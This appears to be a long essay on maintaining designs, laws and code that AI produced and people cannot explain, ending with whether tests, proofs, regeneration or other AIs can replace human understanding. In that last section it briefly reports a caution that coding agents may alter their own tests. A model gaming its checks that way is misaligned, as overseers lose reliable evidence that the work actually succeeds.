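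The team used two evolutionary algorithms. One constructed an antenna from a branching set of instructions, and the other adjusted a list of numbers that described its shape. The initial design process took about 10 hours of computing, according to SpaceNews. The team had the best antenna from each algorithm built, and Hornby and colleagues report that both outperformed the one the mission's antenna contractor had designed by hand. Engineers could establish this without explaining the bends, by measuring the signal and comparing it with what the mission required.

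The requirements changed while the first antennas were going through flight-qualification tests. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that NASA had switched to a different launch vehicle, which would put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The team reran its algorithms with minimal changes, which Tech Briefs reports were mostly to the scoring formulas. The redesign took less than a month, according to SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*.

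The earlier antenna had four symmetrical arms and the new one was a single wire, so the team had discarded the old design and generated another, much as Naur advised new programming teams to do with an old program. This is good evidence that people can change a part's requirements without understanding its shape. But the conditions were favourable, because the people who wrote the algorithms were still available and the satellites had not yet launched.

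### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Deep learning has since brought inverse design to radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and car radar. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues used this approach to design both the metal structures on such chips and the circuits around them. *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, a companion paper by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, describes the basic method. The researchers divide a surface into small elements that can form almost any shape, and optimise the surface without starting from a template.

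Live Science reports that the finished chips outperformed existing designs. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) summarises a later article in which Sengupta described prototypes that beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. A newer model produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Electronics For You more cautiously reports that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them. This more cautious claim is safer, since all these accounts rely on the group's own results.

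Sengupta said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them." This ignorance is less severe than Thompson's, because the physics of these chips is well known and a simulator can predict what a given layout will do. In Weizenbaum's terms, the chips have a robust theory behind them. But engineers lack a short explanation of the layout that would tell them, for instance, which pixels to change to make the amplifier work at a higher frequency. They didn't always have a complete explanation before AI either, since they have long regarded radio design as a "dark art" that depends on experience.

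Strange-looking designs don't always perform well. Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026) describes a hobbyist with almost no antenna experience who used a similar search to generate some antennas. They looked odd and their performance was unimpressive, though roughly what the simulation had predicted.

Newer methods give engineers more influence over the design. For three components of a chip that processes light, researchers gave the algorithm manufacturing limits, such as how sharply a structure could curve. The components were up to 500 times smaller than conventional ones, and the mirrors reflected up to 98.5% of the light, according to Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) presents a model that generates several antenna designs for the same target, so an engineer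 could choose the one that is easiest to understand. It also cites a 2026 paper by Sengupta's group on amplifiers whose style the designer can set anywhere from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive", which means designers can avoid some of the strangeness.

People also still decide what the whole chip is for. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that human engineers generally still develop a chip's architecture and make the fundamental decisions about how it works. In late August 2026, however, the company Architect Labs claimed to have designed a chip almost entirely with AI.

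### Copying, inspecting, repairing and adapting

How much it matters that nobody can explain a part depends on what people need to do with it.

| Task | What people need | Whether they need an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture a copy | A drawing, the materials, the tolerances and a test | No |
| Inspect a copy | The drawing, the requirements and a test | Only to judge conditions that nobody has tested |
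| Repair it | A spare, or a way to find and fix the fault | Only if they can't replace the whole part |
| Change its requirements | The reasons for the old requirements, and a way to redesign the part | Only if they redesign it by hand |

A drawing is enough for manufacturing if it records everything that affects performance. The file for Thompson's circuit listed every cell and connection, but not the small physical differences between areas of silicon. Modern designs seem less fragile. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* says that the inverse-designed microwave parts in its research keep working well despite small manufacturing variations. When nobody can explain a design, the way to find out whether it tolerates such variations is to make several copies and test them all. Thompson similarly planned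 to score each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

Inspectors can confirm that a copy matches the drawing and passes its tests, but they also have to choose which tests to run. An inspector who knows that a circuit keeps time by the natural delays of its components will expect heat to affect it and test it hot and cold. An inspector who doesn't know this might test Thompson's circuit only at 31°C and approve it.

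Repair is easy when a technician can replace the whole part, such as a faulty amplifier module in a ground station. Repairing the part in place is more dangerous if nobody can explain how it works. A technician who looked at a diagram of Thompson's circuit might reasonably disconnect a cell whose signal went nowhere, and the circuit would stop working properly. Testing after every step would not always catch the damage. Freezing any one of certain cells in a corner of the circuit had too small an effect for Thompson's automatic test to detect, but freezing them all had a quite noticeable effect.

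A good simulator can partly replace an explanation of the design. If a scratch has removed some metal from a radio chip, an engineer can draw the damaged shape, simulate it and see whether the scratch accounts for the fault. If the only symptom is a weak signal, the fault is much harder to diagnose because many defects could cause it. In a conventional design, the engineer could locate the fault by measuring the signal between stages, but a single irregular structure may have no such stages.

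When requirements change, somebody needs to know why they were set. The Space Technology 5 team did not need to know why each bend in the antenna was there, but somebody had to know that the antenna's requirements depended on the orbit. Otherwise the team might have launched an antenna that passed its original tests but was wrong for the mission. The maintainer of the payment program has the same problem with the 26-hour wait. In both cases, a record of the reason for the requirement matters more than an explanation of how the design meets it.

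### What it takes to rerun the optimiser

If people can always generate a new design, they may not need to understand the old one. (The same idea in software is to regenerate a program from its specification.) The NASA case shows that this can work, but only while people still have the means to do it. An archive for a design that nobody can explain would need to hold:

- the drawings, materials and manufacturing tolerances;
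- the requirements and the reason for each one;
- the scoring formula, with every constant and weight;
- the search program, its settings and its last set of candidate designs;
- the simulator, in a form that still runs;
- any neural network that stood in for the simulator, and its training data;
- measurements of real copies, and the equipment and instructions needed to repeat them.

Small omissions can ruin such an archive. The two constants in Thompson's formula differed by less than 1%, so an engineer who found them in an old file might replace both with 1. When Thompson did this, the search got stuck on useless circuits that connected the input directly to the output. The last set of candidates is also worth keeping, because adapting a circuit can be much faster than evolving one from scratch. At five seconds a circuit, Thompson's original took about 12 days to reach generation 4,100,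 but adapting it to a new area took only 100 more generations, or about seven hours.

A model's training data can be produced with the help of another model. For its transistor design method, *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* trained one model on 300 simulated examples and used it to help produce 30,000 more for a second model. Correcting an error in the second model might require the first model and the original 300 examples.

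An archive of files can't hold everything. Thompson's algorithm scored circuits on a physical chip, so rerunning it would require a supply of those chips. A factory may also retire the manufacturing process that engineers designed a part for. Sengupta's models can transfer from one process to another, according to a talk announcement by the IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society. That would help, but people would still need data about the new process.

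Nobody may understand the design tool either. The hobbyist featured on Hackaday left most of the programming to language models, but had them add a check with openEMS, an independent open-source simulator. Such a simulator belongs in the archive because it can expose errors in code that nobody has read. A company that orders its designs from an AI supplier's online service may have only the drawings to archive.

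Somebody also has to be able to judge the new design. Sengupta says that designing wireless chips depends on rare skills (Princeton University, 2025). If companies stop training people in those skills because the tools work so well, fewer people will notice when a simulator gives an implausible answer. Engineers could practice these skills and check that the archive still works by rerunning an old design every year or two and comparing the result with the measurements on file.

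Even a perfect rerun can produce a different shape, since several structures may meet the same requirements. Engineers then have to repeat all the tests on the new part. This is manageable for an antenna, which affects the rest of a satellite mainly through its size, its connector and its signal. It would be much harder if an optimiser had designed the whole satellite as one piece. *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a 2026 review of learned models in radio design, found that antennas and filters dominate the research, so most experience so far is with parts that people can remove and replace. Keeping a strange design inside a replaceable part may reduce performance somewhat, but it limits how much people have to redesign and test to change it.

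## Could laws and contracts become too complex for people to maintain?

A legislature can repeal a law that nobody understands, but it may not know what else the repeal will change, because a law's effects have no clear boundary. Reports of AI-drafted law so far describe one short ordinance, one unpublished regulation and several government plans, none of which is a case of law that people can't maintain. The closest case is a French tax program written by people. Officials kept updating it long after they had lost the expertise to extend its programming language.

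### How people maintain a law

Legislatures maintain law mostly by amending it. A new act often consists of instructions for editing older ones, such as "in section 2, replace 30 days with 60". Someone then has to consolidate the law by working these edits into a single current text. In the United States, an office of the House of Representatives does this for the US Code, the collection of general and permanent federal laws. Congress has enacted parts of the Code as law, but the rest is only presumed correct, and the original acts take precedence where the two differ.

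Germany has no official collection of all its consolidated federal laws and their earlier versions, so Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) had to get the texts for *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* from juris, a mostly state-owned company that all branches of the German government rely on.

People who maintain a law or contract need to understand more than its text. A clause may depend on a definition in another chapter or another law. Courts and officials interpret the words in cases the drafters didn't foresee, and their decisions can change what a law requires without changing its text.

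A law works only when people or institutions read it and act on it, whereas a payment program runs even if nobody understands it. Two officials who read an obscure rule differently will treat the same case differently. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martinez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) points out that US legal doctrine requires a law to give ordinary people a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. An illegible law should therefore cause complaints much sooner than illegible code. These early complaints would be a weaker protection if everyone asked an AI what the law required, because the AI might give consistent answers about a text that no person could follow. The law would then keep working, but only through the AI's reading of it.

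### One amendment, several distant effects

Suppose a country has a Heating Act with these invented clauses:

- Section 2: A household is all the people who live at the same address.
- Section 9: A household with a yearly income below €30,000 may claim a heating grant.
- Section 41: Every adult in a household must help repay a grant that the state paid in error.
- Section 58: An official may inspect the bank account of anyone in a household that has claimed a grant.

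Some students claim their own grants even though their parents pay their rent. To stop this, the legislature adds eight words to section 2: "or who share the cost of a home".

For example, a couple might earn €24,000 and pay part of the rent for their adult daughter, a student who earns €8,000. Before the amendment, the parents and daughter counted as two households, and each could claim a grant. Now they count as one household with an income of €32,000, so neither can claim. If the parents don't notice the change and claim again, the daughter has to help repay money she never received, and an official may inspect her bank account. Her younger brother may also lose his free school lunches, because the School Meals Act uses the Heating Act's definition of a household and has an income limit of €25,000.

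Nobody edited sections 9, 41 or 58, or the School Meals Act. A drafter could find them all by searching for the word "household", if they had time to check every result. But the search would not reveal that a divorced man who pays half of his former wife's mortgage may now belong to two households. A court might have to decide which one counts.

The single definition is also useful because the legislature had to make the change in only one place. If each clause had defined a household separately, a drafter could easily have missed one, as the agent did when it changed the waiting period for payments but not for refunds.

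### How much law people already maintain

Katz and colleagues measured the growth of federal statutes in both countries from 1994 to 2018, before AI drafting could have affected them.

| | US, 1994 | US, 2018 | Growth | Germany, 1994 | Germany, 2018 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | 51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | 64% |
| Structural units, such as chapters and sections | 452,400 | 828,100 | 83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | 34% |
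| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | 53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | 81% |

US lawmakers mainly added units, while German lawmakers mainly added cross-references between them. By 2018, German law had a cross-reference about every 53 words, compared with every 239 in US law. Katz and colleagues note that both kinds of growth tend to make law harder to navigate, because readers more often have to combine information from several places.

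These bodies of law are still small compared with the output of coding agents. At 100 words a minute (an illustrative speed for careful reading), one person could read all the US statutes in about 3,500 hours, or less than two working years. The statutes had a net growth of about 300,000 words a year, which would take 50 hours to read. One organisation in Lyu's interviews expected its agents to write 15 million lines of code a month.

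The comparison makes the law look somewhat easier to keep up with than it is, because net growth leaves out text that lawmakers replaced with new text of the same length, and the figures exclude agency regulations, state law and court decisions. But most of the statute book stays the same from one year to the next. Katz and colleagues could match between 94% and 100% of the small subdivisions of each year's text with those of the following year. A lawyer's knowledge of the law therefore goes out of date much more slowly than a developer's knowledge of a codebase that agents keep rewriting.

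Legislatures can prune, too. Germany deliberately reduced its number of federal acts from over 1,800 in 2005 to around 1,550 in 2011. (Fewer acts don't necessarily mean simpler law, since a legislature can merge two acts without deleting a word.)

### What AI has drafted so far

The clearest case of an AI-written law being enacted comes from Porto Alegre in southern Brazil. City councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a law that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that his prompt was 289 characters long, and Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* reports that the answer took 15 seconds. The council passed the bill unanimously, and it came into force on 23 November 2023. Jeantet and Savarese's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising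 new staffer* (2023) reports that Rosário had not changed a word or told his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it.

The city could easily maintain this ordinance. Rosário had chosen a dull subject so that the bill would pass, and any councillor could understand its purpose. The secrecy matters more than the complexity, because colleagues who don't know that an AI wrote a clause have no reason to ask whether anyone chose its details deliberately.

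In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI system that would monitor the effects of laws and recommend changes. It would also link all federal and local laws to court rulings and official procedures in a single map, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The Decoder reports that the government intends AI to draft new laws as well as review existing ones. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a later government white paper put coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law" and provided for human oversight. None of these accounts identifies an enacted law that AI drafted.

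The map could help people as much as it helps AI. In the heating example, it would show a drafter that the School Meals Act uses the same definition. The government also expects to make laws up to 70% faster. If a legislature used all the time saved to pass more laws, it could pass about 3.3 times as many. US statutes would then grow by about a million words a year, which one person could still read in roughly 170 hours.

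Agencies may be able to produce regulations faster than legislatures can pass laws. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with AI. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* reports that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Google's Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not published. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) notes that officials apparently believed AI could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Legal and policy staff usually find out what a rule will affect by doing that work, so an agency that skipped it could publish a readable rule that nobody there had thought through.

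### Hard sentences

An AI that learned to draft from existing laws and contracts may copy their hard-to-read style. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) studied what makes this style hard to read in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*. They compared contracts with nine other kinds of English and ran two experiments with 184 people, who read either legal excerpts or versions that changed certain features but kept the meaning.

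Center-embedding, which means interrupting one clause with another, made the text hardest to understand. MIT News' *Objection* quotes a contract sentence in which a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" separates "any payment or benefit by the Company" from "would be subject to excise tax". The plainer version states the whole rule before defining the term. Rare words such as "lessee" also made the text harder to understand, but the passive voice and unusual capital letters did not.

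MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports a later experiment that tested more than 100 lawyers on the same kind of material. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the original text and more than 50% of the plain version. Nonlawyers had earlier recalled about 38% of the original and 45% to 50% of the plain version, so with plain wording they did at least as well as lawyers who read the original. A second group of lawyers rated simplified contracts as equally enforceable and better overall.

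The enforceability rating is weaker evidence than it seems. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, argues in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams Drafting) that two versions with the same meaning must be equally enforceable, so the question has only one correct answer. He also thinks the extracts were unrealistic. One used "inter se", which he found in only 21 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, versus more than 9,000 for "hereunder". The extract he examined also left out phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which often cause disputes and which some lawyers would be reluctant to give up. The ratings suggest that lawyers would accept shorter sentences, but they don't show that lawyers would replace wording that a court case might depend on.

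Gibson had guessed that sentences become convoluted as lawyers add conditions to old contracts. To test this, Martinez and colleagues asked 200 Americans to each write four laws against crimes and four stories about crimes. For half of these texts, participants received all the details at once. For the other half, they wrote a draft and then revised it to add the rest. The laws contained more center-embedding (clauses placed in the middle of other clauses) than the stories, but revising a draft did not increase it. In a second experiment, 80 people used more center-embedding when they wrote a law as a lawmaker than when they described one as a tour guide. This suggests that people use center-embedding in laws because they think laws should sound that way. However, the participants revised their drafts only once, and decades of amendments might have a different effect.

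If the problem is style, drafters can fix it by writing short sentences, and they could tell an AI to do the same. But clauses that are easy to read, as every clause of the Heating Act already was, do not necessarily make the law around them easier to maintain.

Contracts are usually easier to escape than laws, because they bind only the parties and often end on a fixed date. The parties can also agree to replace a contract they no longer understand. But if an obscure clause favors one of them, that party may refuse.

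### A tax law that became a program

France's tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates income tax with a program based on about 3,500 pages of law. In 1990 it designed its own programming language, M, for the rules. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) explains that the authority later needed to run the calculation several times with different inputs, for example to show taxpayers the effect of a reform. Its staff no longer had the expertise to extend M, so in 1995 they began to add code in another language, C. By 2020 the program had about 90,000 lines of M and 35,000 lines of C, and staff updated both every year as the law changed. The authority did not release the C code because it feared security problems, so nobody outside could reproduce the calculation.

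M also had some unusual rules. This is a simplified example, adapted from one that Merigoux and colleagues give:

```
tax_break = if (children + 0 > 2)
            then max(minimum, tax_owed * 20 / 100)
            else minimum
```

The `+ 0` turns a blank into a zero, which matters because M treats a box that the taxpayer left blank differently from a zero. It ensures that a childless couple who leave the box blank get the minimum tax break. A programmer might delete the `+ 0` because it looks useless. M would then compare a blank with 2, which gives another blank, and the couple's whole result would be blank.

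Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work out rules like this one. They entered invented households into the authority's public tax simulator by hand and compared its answers with their own. This work gave them enough credibility that the authority let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, though they couldn't take any information away. They then wrote a new compiler for M and designed a companion language to replace the C code. The new system passed all the authority's private tests. By 2020 the authority had formally approved the switch to the new system, and the researchers expected it to take a few years.

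The recovery shows how much people can reconstruct when the old program still runs and its owner cooperates. Recovering an AI-drafted law might be harder, because in this case people could still read the tax code to learn what the program was supposed to do. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that the new languages make the calculation more reliable and the tax law itself easier to understand and debate.

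Another language, Catala, is designed to prevent the problem by matching each paragraph of a law with its own code. According to *Catala* (2021), the language uses a form of logic in which a general rule applies unless a higher-priority exception does, as in many statutes. If the Heating Act had a higher income limit for disabled people, a programmer could write that exception beside the paragraph that creates it. When the legislature amended the paragraph, the programmer would know which code to check first. Catala is meant for calculations such as taxes and benefits, and it can't determine whether a landlord gave "reasonable" notice.

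### Revising an AI-drafted code without AI

Imagine a state that has let an AI draft a legal code of 5 million words, and whose legislature then loses confidence in all AI systems. To revise the code, the legislature would need:

- an authoritative current text, with dated earlier versions;
- an index of every definition and every clause that depends on it, including clauses in other laws;
- the reason for each important rule;
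- the court decisions and official guidance that interpret the code;
- people who have drafted and applied laws without AI;
- sample cases with agreed results, such as the student and her parents, to compare the old rules with the new.

Twenty lawyers could read the code and check its cross-references in about three months if the legislature passed no amendments while they worked, but they would need much longer to decide what to change. At 100 words a minute, reading its 5 million words would take about 830 hours. If the code had as many cross-references per word as German law, it would contain about 94,000, and spending five minutes on each would take another 7,800 hours.

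The reasons behind an AI-drafted clause could be harder to recover, like the reason for the payment program's 26-hour wait. Human lawmakers don't always record their reasons either, but their debates and committee reports often explain what they wanted. For an AI-drafted clause, the best record may be the prompt, if somebody kept it. Rosário's one-sentence prompt explains the purpose of his ordinance quite well, but a prompt that short would explain very little about a whole building code.

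Repealing the whole code at once would be reckless, because people would hold permits, pensions and contracts that depended on it, and the law it replaced might refer to agencies that no longer existed. The legislature would probably have to leave most of the code in force and replace it one subject at a time. It could start with the rules on criminal penalties and official powers, where a mistake might do the most harm.

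All of this requires people who can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues predict that workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, and this applies to legal drafters as well as programmers. A ministry that lets AI write nearly all its regulations could keep a few drafters in practice by having them write some by hand, including amendments to text the AI wrote.

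## Can tests, proofs or other AIs replace human understanding?

Tests, proofs and other AIs can do much of the work that now requires maintainers to understand code or a document. None of them can recover why something was done if nobody recorded the reason, and some help only while people have an AI they trust. Still, the case for doing without human understanding is fairly strong, because people already rely on many things they don't understand, and human reviewers miss a lot.

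### The case for not understanding the code

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the most direct case against human review. It lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of what is changing. It argues that coding agents can now serve all four at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and according to one analysis, reviews at Microsoft rarely catch deep errors in logic.

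Monperrus thinks having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. Reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass, and the queue of changes to review grows as agents get faster. He would have an independent agent review most changes and have people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

The review records from the company that doubled its output fit his description of overloaded reviewers. His argument about knowledge is weaker. He cites research that found review is valuable mainly because it spreads knowledge and makes code easier to maintain, then proposes that agents write explanations whenever a change is merged. But an explanation only helps if somebody reads and absorbs it, and the students in Balepur's study who asked their agent to explain the project understood it no better than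 the others. A company that gave up human review would lose a regular occasion for a second person to learn the code, though it may not mind if it never expects a handover.

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar defends ignorance more generally. He argues that a team might sensibly take on cognitive debt to move faster, just as families take out mortgages and businesses borrow to grow. He also points out that programmers have always relied on abstraction, which lets them forget the layers below. People who write phone apps don't also keep the compiler, the processor and the physics of its transistors in mind. They need to understand the layer that matters for the decision they are making.

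This is a good reply to anyone who wants people to understand everything. But unlike a borrower, who knows how much they owe, a team can't easily measure what it has failed to understand. And when app developers forget about the compiler, other people still know how to repair it, but there may be nobody who knows how to repair a payment program that an agent wrote for one company.

Haldar claims that agents are as dependable as compilers for some kinds of apps, but he doesn't claim this for other software. He thinks the present stage is awkward because agents are almost good enough. People have to watch for rare failures while losing the everyday work that taught them how the system behaves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial control room operators in 1983.

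In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) recount how programmers came to trust compilers. As checking the machine code by hand became impractical, engineers developed standard test suites, correctness proofs and randomised comparisons between compilers. Ferris and Bonilla caution that coding agents have a harder job, because they must guess what an unclear request means and may alter their own tests.

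### Tests sample behaviour

The test for the 26-hour payment rule tries two cases, 25 hours and 26 hours after approval. If an agent changed `>=` to `==` in the function, both would still pass. But the program would then pay an invoice only if it checked the invoice exactly 26 hours after approval, so most suppliers would never get paid. A third case, at 27 hours, would catch this. A larger program has too many possible inputs to test them all, so somebody has to guess which ones matter.

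The best evidence on what tests miss comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR used a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, in which an automated grader runs tests on each solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them.

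Maintainers approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR scaled its results to count 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some failed to solve the problem.

The result shows that passing the tests is a much lower standard than satisfying a maintainer, but METR does not treat it as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

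Tests written by agents can be even weaker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the agents' tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. The researchers also measured 30 merged fixes themselves and found that nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

Tests are still among the most useful things in a handover. New maintainers can run them without any AI, and a failing test often points to the part they have just broken. But they have to find out what the tests cover, and if nobody recorded why the code was written as it was, they can't learn that from the tests.

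### Proofs cover every case of a stated property

A formal proof can show that, for every possible input, a program follows its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. A separate program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Klein et al. (2009) proved that its C code matches an abstract specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and 7,500 of them were verified at the time, according to the research group Trustworthy Systems. The specification had 4,900 lines and the proof had 200,000, or about 23 for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including research and new tools.

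The proof ruled out crashes and infinite loops in the kernel, as long as its assumptions about the hardware and the unverified parts hold. Proving the C code correct also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 already found through ordinary use and other development work.

Small optimisations were cheap to verify again, but some other changes were not:

| Change to seL4 | Design and programming | Specification and proof |
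| --- | --- | --- |
| A call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | Less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| A scheduler that keeps separate parts from leaking information | 1.8 person-months | 18.5 person-months |

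The last row comes from Klein et al. (2014) and includes the work of making the specification deterministic. The reply permissions took a lot of work despite their small size because they broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Some conditions the team needed for the new proof turned out to be false, so the team had to handle special cases or change the assumptions and prove them again for the whole kernel.

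People who inherited seL4 without understanding it could safely try a small optimisation, because the checker would reject the proof if the new code no longer matched the specification. But a rejected proof may mean that the code is wrong, or only that the argument needs another step, and it takes expertise to tell which. According to the 2009 paper, the proof also can't guarantee that the specification describes what users want. For example, a proof that the payment program always waits 26 hours wouldn't show whether it needs to wait that long.

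Experts have maintained the seL4 proof. By 2021 it had grown to a million lines and covered three processor architectures, according to Klein and Kolanski's *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (2021). They see changing proofs as extra work that comes with changing software, and recommend modular proofs and more automation to reduce it.

AI may greatly reduce the effort that proofs require. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents a system that writes complete proofs of seL4 theorems and explains each step. The usual checker then accepts or rejects the proof. An unread proof is much safer than unread code, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on the honesty or skill of whoever wrote the proof. People need to read only the specification and the assumptions. But if nobody understands the proof, the next large change may leave people unable to repair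 the proof as well as the code, and the proof is many times longer.

### Regeneration keeps only what somebody wrote down

Another way to avoid understanding old code is to throw it away. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, proposes that people maintain a specification S made up of requirements, contracts, interfaces, tests and objectives. An agent G generates the program from it:

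A₀ = G(S₀), and after a change in the requirements, A₁ = G(S₁)

The agent writes each new version of the program from the updated specification instead of editing the old code, so tangled code can't accumulate over many edits. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) notes that engineers already work this way in narrow fields, for example when they generate certified code for embedded devices from models. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that people should review the specification instead of the generated code.

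Early experiments worked on small programs. Di Santi had an agent write ten versions of a program that decides who may access what, each from the same specification and without seeing the others. All ten matched a separately written reference program on the fixed test cases and 1,000 random ones. Most companies have no reference program for their own systems except the old code they want to replace.

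*Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes an experiment by Thomas Bartz-Beielstein, who deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. Each version passed all 37 evaluations. Claude worked from 805 lines of records, 453 of them evaluation code, which is more than three lines to maintain for every line of the module. The ratio might be lower for a larger program, but nobody has shown that it is.

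The main danger is losing behaviour that users rely on and nobody specified. Suppose a payment program lists approved invoices from oldest to newest, although its specification doesn't mention the order. For years, another team's program has paid from the top of the list until the day's budget runs out. An agent then regenerates the payment program, and the new version lists the same invoices alphabetically by supplier. Every test passes, but suppliers near the end of the alphabet may wait months to be paid.

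Engineers at Google call the underlying problem Hyrum's Law. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. In their example, which also involves order, programmers rely on the sequence in which a collection happens to return its elements, even though experts know that it may change.

Old code also contains lessons from past failures. Fowler, in *Regenerative Software*, points to the retries, timeouts and exceptions in mature systems that nobody wrote down elsewhere. Treude imagines a service whose developers added a retry safeguard after an incident but never documented or tested it. An agent that rewrote the service using only its documentation and tests would leave out the safeguard, and the same kind of incident might happen again.

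Using the old program as the specification avoids some of this. In a project that Treude cites, agents replaced about half a million lines of code across 86 services, and the team ran the same tests on both versions. The team discarded the agents' first set of tests because it checked nothing. This method carries over old bugs along with useful behaviour, and it can miss whatever the tests don't exercise.

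A specification also has to stay current. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes developers who change the code and put off updating the specification, often permanently, while the tests keep passing. Regenerating the code from an outdated specification would undo years of repairs. A company can prevent this by forbidding direct edits to the code, but the specification then needs enough detail to settle every question that matters. A practitioner quoted by Treude warns that at that point specifications "start looking suspiciously like code".

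Good records would help with any handover. People without AI could use them to write a new program by hand, which is roughly what Naur advised. Studying the code is less worthwhile if AI regenerates it, because each new version may have a different structure, but knowledge of the specification stays useful for longer.

### Another AI may share the first one's blind spots

Having a different AI explain and repair the artifact requires the least from people. This works if that AI is available, capable enough and independent enough of the AI that built the artifact.

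Independence matters most for checking. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they have the same blind spots, both still miss 40%, and the second review adds nothing. Two AIs may also lack the same information. As *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues, an AI reviewer with no outside specification can compare the code only with itself. Such a reviewer could read the 26-hour rule many times and find nothing wrong with it.

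Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%, still missing more than two errors in five. Two reviews by the other developer's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some or all of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Some of the same-model reviews were also recorded as transcriptions, without the original output.

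Other comparisons are less favourable to mixing models. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code changes and found that they largely caught the same bugs. Adding a second model mainly added false alarms, and in 19 cases no model found anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same company and among larger models.

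This weakens Monperrus's proposal to address blind spots by requiring several agents to agree before they approve a change. Agreement still catches some mistakes, but agreement among five models is weaker evidence that a change is correct than agreement among five independent reviewers.

After an ordinary supplier failure, it matters less whether the replacement AI is completely independent of the first model, because a competitor's AI may share some of the same blind spots and still do the job about as well. The customer should have kept the code, tests and records where the old supplier can't cut off access to them.

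A loss of trust in all strong AI would be much harder to deal with. It might happen if people discovered that models from several companies had the same hidden flaw. Because different models' errors overlap, people who suspected one supplier could then come to suspect them all.

| What people have | If one supplier fails | If people distrust all strong AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | The new AI can run and extend them | People can run them, but must check what AI-written tests cover |
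| Proofs | The new AI can repair them after a change | They still hold for the current version, but people must repair them by hand |
| A specification | The new AI can regenerate the program | People can write a new program by hand, if they have time |
| Another AI | It can take over if it is capable enough | Only a weaker AI that people still trust can help |

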